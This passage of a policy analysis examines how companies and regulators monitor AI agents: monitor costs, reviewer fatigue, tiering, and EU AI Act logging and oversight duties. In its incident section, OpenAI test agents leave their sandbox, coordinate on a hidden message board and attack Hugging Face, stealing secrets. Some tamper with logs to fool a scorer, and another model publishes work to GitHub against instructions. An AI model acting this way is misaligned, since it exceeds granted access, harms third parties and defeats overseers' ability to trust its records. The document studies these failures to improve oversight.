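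Cunningham and colleagues also looked at whether their classifiers made the same errors. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This supports using different kinds of evidence, but a lower correlation doesn't show that the classifiers are independent. Because the comparison used attempted jailbreaks, it also doesn't show how often the classifiers raise the same false alarm.

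These costs are for filtering exchanges between users and a model, not for judging agents' plans. The classifiers look for information about dangerous weapons, which is forbidden for every customer. A monitor for the invoice agent has to apply the manufacturer's own rules and may need to read several earlier steps. The manufacturer also can't run a probe on a closed model, but it could use fixed rules, which take little compute, as the first stage instead.

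OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents is a closer comparison. It also starts with classifiers that read activations, then uses more compute-intensive models to examine actions, available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work it monitors, though the figure varies widely by workload. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a company spokesperson tied the figure to internal research. For customers' agents that use GPT-6 Astra with tools, OpenAI reports only a "significant compute cost". Anthropic achieved its 1% figure on a narrower task, so a buyer shouldn't use it to budget for monitoring an agent.

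Anthropic has also built a two-stage check for tool calls in Claude Code, its coding agent. In a test on 10,000 real calls, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% and the full system 0.4%, according to the blog gu-log (2026). The system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. At those rates, a company whose agents take 100,000 steps a day would get about 400 false alerts a day, and the system would miss one or two of the 10 harmful steps. Reviewing a day's alerts would take 34 hours, compared with two and a half in the earlier example.

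### How well people review alerts

The arithmetic so far assumes that a person recognises every real alert within five minutes. Evidence from Claude Code suggests that this assumption is much too generous. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users tire of these requests and stop paying close attention.

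Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of these requests are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The software site Hyrax reports a more informative test, which used dangerous commands. Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) caught the dangerous command, while Anthropic's software blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

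Anthropic used these results to justify making automatic approval the default for many customers, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. The results also don't apply directly to a company's alert reviewers. Almost all coding requests are harmless, whereas one in three alerts might be real after a good follow-up check, so reviewers have more reason to look carefully. But if they did no better than the testers, they would stop only about one of the nine harmful steps that reached them.

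People may be better at reviewing plans than individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual requests. This suggests that users read plans before answering, but it doesn't prove that they notice dangerous ones, since some rejections are probably about taste or efficiency. For the invoice agent, showing the head of finance one plan with both payments would probably work better than two separate approval requests for €9,200.

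Security teams also have more alerts than they can review carefully. Srikumar and Nguyen write that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. They add that reviewers of agents often need expertise in the agent's work. If a bank's monitor flags a decision about a new client, the reviewer has to tell a defensible judgment from a discriminatory one, which may take longer than five minutes.

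Better agents can make the reviewer's job harder. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that people become complacent when an agent works correctly most of the time. They draw on observations in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test coding agents. They also point out that an agent loses much of its practical value if someone has to review every action.

Passi and Singh think people can intervene effectively only if they understand what the agent can do, see enough of its actions, and have real control over it. A pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Companies should therefore give reviewers time, training, authority and expertise in the subject. Otherwise, reviewers may be blamed for failures they had no fair chance to prevent. For example, the manufacturer's head of finance can provide very little oversight if 200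 payment alerts arrive on a busy afternoon, even if the company has formally made that person responsible for it.

### Deciding what to monitor closely

A company with limited money and reviewers has to decide which agents need the most attention. In September 2025, Partnership on AI published a framework to help with this decision, based on stakes, reversibility and affordances (what an agent's design enables it to do).

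Partnership on AI lists summarising content as a low-stakes task, but the same kind of agent can require different treatment depending on its access and design:

| | Meeting summariser | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Low for routine meetings; high if it has access to sensitive personal or financial data | High, because it has access to financial data and can cause direct losses |
| Reversibility | Staff can correct a draft; they can't reliably take back an email | Low once the bank has executed a payment |
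| Affordances | Few if it follows a fixed workflow and keeps no memory between meetings | Many if it chooses its own tools and remembers earlier runs |
| Sensible monitoring | Occasional review of summaries; a check before any email | A check before every payment, with a slower monitor reading the run |

The framework doesn't combine the factors into a score, so companies have to decide how to weigh them. A payment agent with a fixed workflow has few affordances, but it still needs a check before each payment because limiting its affordances doesn't make its payments reversible. A slower monitor might be less important for this agent, since the agent has fewer ways to surprise the company.

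In July 2026, Srikumar, who co-wrote the framework, and Nguyen developed the idea into an argument for tiered monitoring. They think companies currently choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets, and compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor based on the price of the sensors. They also note that the share of agents' tools that can take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

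Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to record enough detail to be useful without keeping every reasoning step and tool call, and to concentrate monitoring on high-stakes uses. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less monitoring than one that checks a loan application. This approach is modelled on network security, where companies often record only a sample of traffic, such as one packet in 1,000, and watch the riskiest parts of the network more closely.

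Sampling can reveal drift, but it works less well for finding a single harmful run. If the manufacturer examined one invoice run in 1,000, it would almost certainly miss the split payment, so every payment still needs its own check.

One objection is that companies should restrict agents instead of monitoring them. In a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access, an agent can't make a payment no matter what it plans. This avoids waiting for a monitor's verdict or relying on tired reviewers. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that such limits matter, but they argue that limits only work against failures someone has predicted, and they want monitoring for the rest.

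Their reply is persuasive for agents that need real access to do their job. A payment agent in a sandbox can't pay anyone, and once the manufacturer gives it access to real payments, it can misuse that access. Sandboxes also need maintenance because, as Anthropic notes, someone has to configure each new capability. But monitors can miss unexpected failures, especially if they only check for known violations. For the meeting summariser, a sandbox that prevents it from sending emails may be cheaper and more reliable than a monitor that reads every summary.

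A company can put the result in its governance platform's inventory, with each agent's tier, the steps that must wait for a verdict, and the person who reviews its alerts. But it shouldn't set tiers by looking only at individual agents, because the five agents that contact the same customer could all land in the lowest tier. A horizontal platform that covers all five could give their shared access to the customer a higher tier than any agent has on its own.

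## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about monitoring

In the best-documented agent incident of 2026, OpenAI already had monitors that could read its agents' reasoning, but they weren't running on the agents that broke into another company's systems. The table shows when each of four incidents started, was detected and was disclosed.

| Incident | Start | Detection | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
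| Internal Meta agent exposes data | March | Exposure ended after two hours | Date unclear |
| OpenAI agent opens non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August, by OpenAI | 10 September, to the government |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July; OpenAI had an alert on 19 July and made the link on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
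| Incident in an OpenAI training run | 20 September | September; OpenAI stopped the run | September |

In the Meta case, the data was exposed for two hours. That duration doesn't establish how quickly the exposure was detected, or whether a monitor or an employee detected it.

OpenAI took between six and eleven weeks to learn that its agent had opened files on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the government 84 days after the event. A company that deleted its agents' reasoning after 30 days to protect privacy would no longer have had the reasoning from the event by the time it learned of it.

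The Hugging Face case offers much more evidence, because OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed accounts of what the agents did and wrote.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, and had disabled some safeguards to see their full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they left each other messages on a shared server, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They did this mainly to find out how the test would score them.

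OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop.

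On 5 July, after the agents' activity had disabled the shared server, another alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it, but the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board or its significance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

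Hugging Face detected the attack first. It contained the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its staff later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

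Two days later, a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's systems. The alert came just over eight days after the agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face, and it wasn't about Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

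Responders were also slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and created an administrator account. They read the secrets at 14:43, so pausing the runs within half an hour of the alert would probably have prevented both.

### What the agents had written

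For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 traces that included the raw chain of thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

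Many agents wrote that they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it.

These statements would have been especially useful to a monitor because hacking is the assigned task in ExploitGym, so a monitor that looked only for hacking would have flagged legitimate runs too. To distinguish legitimate runs from unauthorized attacks, a monitor would have needed a way to identify each agent's permitted target, which the agents' reasoning often included. A monitor that read only actions would have needed this information from another source, such as a record of each test's approved scope.

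Some agents refused to take part, and their reasoning also contained evidence of the attack. One called the others' actions "clearly unethical". METR found no agent that tried to alert a person, and only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, while others saw no easy way to do it. A company could give its agents a reporting channel, but these findings don't show whether the agents would use it.

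Nobody appears to have been reading the agents' reasoning at the time. OpenAI had been monitoring the reasoning in many of its training runs and in most of its internal use of coding agents, but these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Staff had seen the earlier message board in May and June. Nothing in OpenAI's timeline indicates that anyone read the July board before the alert on 19 July.

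The traces weren't entirely reliable either. METR found that agents had altered the recorded result of a tool call in at least 96 of them, about 7%. These were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they describe different records.

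A monitor that checks actions should therefore get its record from a system the agent can't change. For the invoice agent, the bank's list of payments would be more reliable evidence than the agent's own trace. The chain of thought can also help, since the ExploitGym agents wrote openly about their plans to tamper with the records.

Analyzing the traces afterwards took METR's team six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 of computing credits. The traces were often many millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. They also had to estimate when individual actions happened, because the traces recorded only the approximate start and end of each run.

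GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. A reviewer based on GPT-5.6 Sol suggested the change might be less concerning because other agents had approved it. A monitor built on the same model could make the same mistake during a run.

OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report and limited how much raw reasoning METR could quote. METR writes that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

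### Whether monitoring would have stopped the attack

OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitors would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and had been coordinating for more than two days by then.

But OpenAI made this claim in hindsight. During its investigation, it improved its monitors' ability to catch the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident, and it doesn't say how much the claim depends on those improvements. OpenAI also doesn't report how many false alarms the monitors would have raised, and METR didn't test the claim.

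An earlier page might not have been enough. On 27 June, responders had already found agents using an improvised message board, but the test continued. The staff on call would also have needed clear instructions on when to stop a run.

The case doesn't settle whether it is better to monitor reasoning or actions. OpenAI also has an "auto-review" system, in which another model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But OpenAI hadn't used it in the ExploitGym tests, so the attack didn't test either kind of monitor.

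Changing agents' instructions and surrounding software may have been more effective than monitoring. When OpenAI used those from its ChatGPT product in a later test, agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the attack, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The post is about an internal model designed to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI had allowed limited, monitored use of the model, then paused access after noticing unwanted actions.

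In one case, the model published its work on the public code-sharing site GitHub, although it had been told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants in the competition had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cited it. Monitoring helped OpenAI prevent further incidents, but it couldn't undo the publication.

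Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews each run as a whole instead of judging each action separately. If it detects that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm is false. This safeguard relies on the user to decide carefully, even though they may be eager for the task to finish. Reviewing a single session may also miss coordination between agents in separate runs, as in the Hugging Face attack.

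OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, but OpenAI gives no figures. It judged all the missed actions to be low-severity. One of these was a command that would have shut down every process the agent had permission to stop. It failed only because it timed out, and another company might reasonably consider it serious.

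After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set out to monitor the reasoning of all workloads in which a model is connected to tools, but the requirement it announced in August was narrower. It covers evaluations and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and all tool use by models in the same class as GPT-6 Astra. The requirement would have covered the GPT-5.6 Sol agents in the attack, and probably those based on the internal model that did most of the damage. Models less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol could still use tools without reasoning monitors.

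OpenAI also changed what happens after an alarm. The monitors now notify both security and research staff, which could help avoid another communication gap like the one in early July. Besides the 30-minute targets for alerts and reviews, OpenAI is building software to end a test if nobody answers the page promptly, and tools to stop all runs of a particular type at once. It is also defining who can stop a run or approve its restart, and which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Such an escalation rule would have applied to the message board that responders found on 27 June.

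The incident on 20 September happened 25 days after OpenAI published these plans. It suggests that OpenAI's containment was still inadequate. But OpenAI stopped the training run, which is what the new procedures are meant to achieve, so the incident isn't clear evidence that the monitoring failed.

### From test agents to business agents

Most of these incidents involved agents that developers were testing, training or using internally. The conditions in ExploitGym were unusual even for a test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents could also work for far longer than OpenAI's products normally allow. An invoice agent has an easier task and less time to look for ways around its restrictions.

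OpenAI also had far more access to its agents than the manufacturer has. The incidents therefore can't be used to estimate how often a business agent will cause harm or how well a governance platform would detect it.

An inventory that lists unmonitored agents would have shown that the ExploitGym tests had no reasoning monitors. That might not have changed anything, because OpenAI had deliberately disabled some safeguards for these tests and might have recorded the missing monitors as an approved exception.

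A shared record of incidents might have helped more. The warnings in May, June and July all involved agents misusing the same shared server software, but the leaders handling the July incident didn't have all the information. They could have learned from a single record of the warnings that the message board had existed for weeks. This supports having a common base of information, but it isn't evidence that any current platform would have prevented the attack.

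Published incidents are also little help in estimating how often monitoring works. METR documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This count doesn't include runs that went well or harmful runs that monitors stopped.

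Companies seldom publish failures that monitoring prevented. OpenAI's July post is a partial exception, but it doesn't include the number of problems the monitors caught. METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. If companies also published near misses, buyers could compare the harmful runs a monitor stopped with those it missed.

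## What laws and standards require of agent monitoring

After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations, senior European Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. The monitoring articles of the EU's AI Act require companies to write documents, keep logs and give staff the power to intervene, but only for some agents, and they don't mention agents' reasoning.

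### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act is a binding regulation, and its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III include recruitment, creditworthiness assessment, education and law enforcement. The model that screens the manufacturer's job applicants would therefore fall within the high-risk rules. Paying suppliers isn't among the Annex III uses, so the manufacturer's invoice agent would probably fall outside those rules, however much money it can move.

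The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* says that the ordinary rules for AI systems and models apply to them, and that the Commission's regulatory thinking on agents is "only preliminary at this stage".

In May 2026 the European Commission also published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Under these guidelines, a provider that markets an agent for almost any task, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, may find that its agent counts as high-risk. A bank can't avoid the rules by having an employee approve each decision either. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice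 can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A company that builds its own agent for a high-risk purpose can become a provider under the Act, even if it licenses the model inside the agent from someone else. It then has the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500 points out that these dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't expect another delay if technical standards are late.

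High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. For agents, it could be difficult to decide what counts as a significant change. If a bank introduces a loan agent in October 2027 and the provider replaces the underlying model a year later, the bank's own software may stay the same while the agent behaves differently and its reasoning becomes harder to monitor.

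### Logs, oversight and monitoring after sale

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider and deployer. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end time of each use. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record for other high-risk systems.

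Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Six months would have been enough for the Australian Medicare incident, which OpenAI discovered within eleven weeks. It may be too short for a loan applicant who complains a year after a refusal, so a lending system may need a longer period.

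Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities "without undue delay". If it identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately. Neither duty sets a deadline for discovering the problem. A deployer that takes ten weeks to notice a harmful run and reports it the day it notices has met the reporting duty, though an authority might still find its monitoring inadequate.

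*Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". Those overseeing a system must be able to monitor it, detect anomalies, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not be enough, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved dangerous commands.

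*Article 72* requires the provider to monitor the system after sale and to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" about its performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could cover failures such as five agents contacting the same customer. *Recital 155*, part of the explanatory text that accompanies the articles, gives corrective action "in a timely manner" as one purpose of this monitoring. Article 72 requires a written monitoring plan but sets no time limit.

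### A loan agent under these articles

Suppose an EU bank builds an agent to screen loan applications. The agent reads the application, requests a credit report, checks bank statements, calculates whether the applicant can afford the repayments, and recommends approval or refusal. The bank is both provider and deployer, so it could prepare the following records:

| Provision | Records the bank could keep |
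|---|---|
| Article 12 | Time-stamped entries for the application, each tool call with its arguments and result, the versions of the model and instructions, and the recommendation |
| Articles 19 and 26 (logs) | The same entries, searchable by application, for six months or longer |
| Article 26 (monitoring) | Alerts, investigations and any suspension, plus the records that financial rules on internal governance require |
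| Article 14 | The reviewers' names, training and authority, tests of the stop procedure, and every recommendation that staff changed |
| Article 72 | A monitoring plan and regular analyses of errors, approval rates and interactions with other agents |

The governance documents alone would not be enough. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often present an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It calls for a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Many companies also have a retention policy but can't prove that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone can retrieve that system's logs.

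Article 26 of the AI Act treats a bank or other financial institution as having met its duty to monitor an AI system if it complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law. Article 72 lets it build the provider's monitoring into plans it already has under that law. The bank still has to assign competent people to oversee the agent, keep its logs and suspend it if it presents a risk. But how closely the bank must monitor the agent's runs may depend more on its financial supervisor than on the AI Act. A lender not subject to those governance rules would not have this option.

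### Is a log without the chain of thought enough?

A log that records an agent's actions in detail would probably satisfy Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which refers to "events" and doesn't require a record of the reasons behind them. *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, from AAIF, a foundation that supports open standards for agents, notes that the important event for an agent is often an action rather than an answer.

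A stricter reading is also hard to defend. A duty to log raw reasoning would prevent banks from using the main closed models for high-risk tasks in the usual way, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't return it through their ordinary interfaces. A legislator that intended such a large restriction would probably have stated it.

Still, a very thin log could fall short of Article 12, because the log has to contain enough information for the purposes the article lists. A trace with only the operation type and the provider's name would satisfy OpenTelemetry's mandatory fields, but it would hardly help anyone identify a risk.

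Suppose the loan agent refuses a loan to a woman whose bank statements show parental benefit. Its stated reason is that the repayments are too high for her income, but its chain of thought includes the sentence "Parental benefit, so she may not return to work full time." A reviewer who reads that sentence can immediately recognise possible discrimination.

Without the chain of thought, the bank can still investigate. If the log contains the full application and the versions of the model and instructions, staff can run the application again with salary in place of the benefit and compare the results. They would have to repeat the test several times because the agent's answers may vary. They can also compare refusal rates for similar applicants with and without parental benefit. These methods take longer, and reruns become impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model, but they also work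 when the chain of thought leaves out the real reason.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) is stricter on drift, concluding that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" can't currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. One difficulty is deciding whether an agent's changing behaviour is adaptation its provider expected or a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider didn't foresee in its original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. The paper's conclusion is limited to untraceable drift, and a bank that can compare tool calls, inputs and results over many months may be able to trace a change without reading any reasoning.

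If the bank records the agent's reasoning, its duties may increase. A reasoning summary that the agent's software saves automatically could count as a log, and the bank would then have to keep it for six months unless data protection law required otherwise. That would conflict with deleting the text after a few days to protect privacy. A cautious legal department might turn the summaries off, which would leave a monitor with less to read. Guidance on whether reasoning text counts as an "event" would help avoid this.

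The bank might get more information through its contracts. According to AAIF, the Act requires written agreements covering the information and technical help a high-risk system's provider needs from its suppliers. The bank could ask the model company for reasoning summaries, or for tests of how well a monitor works with them. The company could reply that compliance doesn't depend on either, and the bank would struggle to prove otherwise from Articles 12 and 14.

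The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models comes closer to the subject. Companies that sign it commit to assessing and reducing severe risks from their models. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning among the measures that signatories can use. But the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, not to AI systems built on those models. The chapter therefore covers companies that already have the raw reasoning and gives the bank no right to read it.

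### Voluntary standards and bank guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It advises organisations to keep an inventory of their AI systems, monitor how they behave in use, and have a way to deactivate any that don't perform as intended. A company could apply all of this to an agent, but the framework predates today's agents and doesn't specify how to monitor one during a run.

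NIST began more specific work in February 2026 with its AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its aims as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. Better identity standards would help the bank establish which agent requested a credit report, but not why the agent refused the applicant. The initiative creates no duty to monitor, although the law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects that the resulting standards could influence procurement requirements and supervisory actions. A bank might then have to follow a voluntary standard because a customer or supervisor insists on it.

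Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026, which is also voluntary. It advises organisations to limit agents' autonomy and access to tools, and to define checkpoints at which a person must approve an action. These measures are closer to inline control than a general duty to keep records is. For the loan agent, a checkpoint before every refusal would let an employee intervene, but the employee would need enough information to recognise a bad refusal.

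ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard from 2023, covers how organisations manage AI. Its controls include monitoring AI systems and recording event logs while the systems are in use. An outside auditor can certify that a company's management system complies, but doesn't judge every run, so the manufacturer could hold a valid certificate even when its invoice agent splits a payment.

US bank guidance leaves an even larger gap, because the Federal Reserve's revised guidance excludes agents and the OCC's November framework creates no new requirements. A US bank that chose to keep the records the OCC mentions could reconstruct the loan agent's actions afterwards from tool calls and results. The framework distinguishes between approving an action beforehand and supervising an agent that works independently. This gives examiners a reason to ask about run-time control, but doesn't oblige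 the bank to choose it.

### Records or run-time control

The EU rules can be read as mainly rewarding record-keeping, which would favour horizontal governance platforms. The wording gives this reading considerable support. Article 12 requires "recording", Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep logs, and Article 72 requires a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The same articles apply to the loan agent and to software that screens job applicants, so a bank has good reason to manage the evidence for both in one place.

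*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment that certain deployers must complete before they use a high-risk system. The Commission plans to turn the template into an automated tool. A platform that already holds each agent's purpose, owner and policies could supply many of the answers.

The rules on biometric identification strengthen this reading. Article 14 generally prohibits a deployer from acting on an identification until at least two people have verified it, and Article 12 sets minimum log contents for the same kind of system. The legislator therefore knew how to require a hold before an action and how to specify a log's contents, but did neither for credit decisions.

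The opposing reading is based on the word "effectively" in Article 14. Oversight must be effective while the system is in use, and the measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A person who reads the log the next morning can't interrupt an agent that finished a harmful run in 40 seconds. On this view, a stop button on a fast agent is useful only if software detects the problem and either pauses the step or alerts someone in time to press it.

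But "during the period in which they are in use" could mean each run or the months in which the bank uses the agent. Article 14 also requires that people be able to monitor and intervene "as appropriate and proportionate", but it doesn't require them to watch every decision.

The amount of run-time control that is proportionate should probably depend on the consequences of intervening late. Suppose the loan agent screens 60 applications an hour from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. and begins to misread income statements at 9 p.m. By morning it has processed 540 applications with the fault. If it has only recommended refusals, staff can stop it at 8 a.m., correct the recommendations and approve the applicants who qualify. The wait is a nuisance for applicants, and may be worse for someone who needed the money that night, but the bank can reverse most decisions.

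If the agent also pays out approved loans instantly, the bank could have sent money to hundreds of people who can't afford the repayments. Pressing a stop button at 8 a.m. won't reverse those payments. This makes the case much stronger for holding payments, or at least for an automatic limit that suspends the agent after an unusual number of approvals. Both controls can work without the chain of thought.

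So the wording of Article 14 supports run-time control for fast agents whose actions are hard to reverse, but not a general duty to monitor every agent's reasoning. It doesn't favour specialised products over horizontal ones. A horizontal platform that connects the inventory to a check on payments could help with both the records and the intervention. If the platform stores only policies and attestations, the bank would need other software for its logs and stop procedure.

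Under the stricter reading, the bank would also need the inventory to decide which steps to hold. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that providers begin with an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, which is far more detailed than a traditional register of models.

### Guidance and enforcement still to come

The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations of providers and deployers. For agents, the guidelines would be most useful if they settled whether human oversight is "effective" when an agent can finish an irreversible action before anyone can respond. They could also specify whether a log must include an agent's instructions, intermediate messages and available reasoning. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring after sale by 2 September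 2027, three months before the duties for loan agents begin. Requiring providers to report how quickly they detect and stop a harmful run would push companies towards run-time monitoring, whereas requiring only quarterly error rates would favour periodic review.

This work may not cover agents. Uuk reports that at a meeting on 16 November, the AI Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents and AI companions as possible subjects for its advice.

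Enforcement against model providers has started. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies, its first regulatory move under the Act. According to Uuk, by November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. If it treated making models harder to monitor as a failure to manage risk, providers would have a legal reason to keep reasoning readable, though deployers would still have no right to see it.

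The first test for deployers will come after 2 December 2027, when an authority investigates a harmful run by a high-risk agent. Suppose the loan agent has paid out hundreds of bad loans overnight, and the bank can show complete logs, a trained reviewer and a working stop button that nobody pressed until morning. If the authority accepts this as effective oversight, companies will have little legal reason to buy more than good records. If it fines the bank because nothing stopped the agent during the night, run-time control will become part of compliance for agents that can move money.
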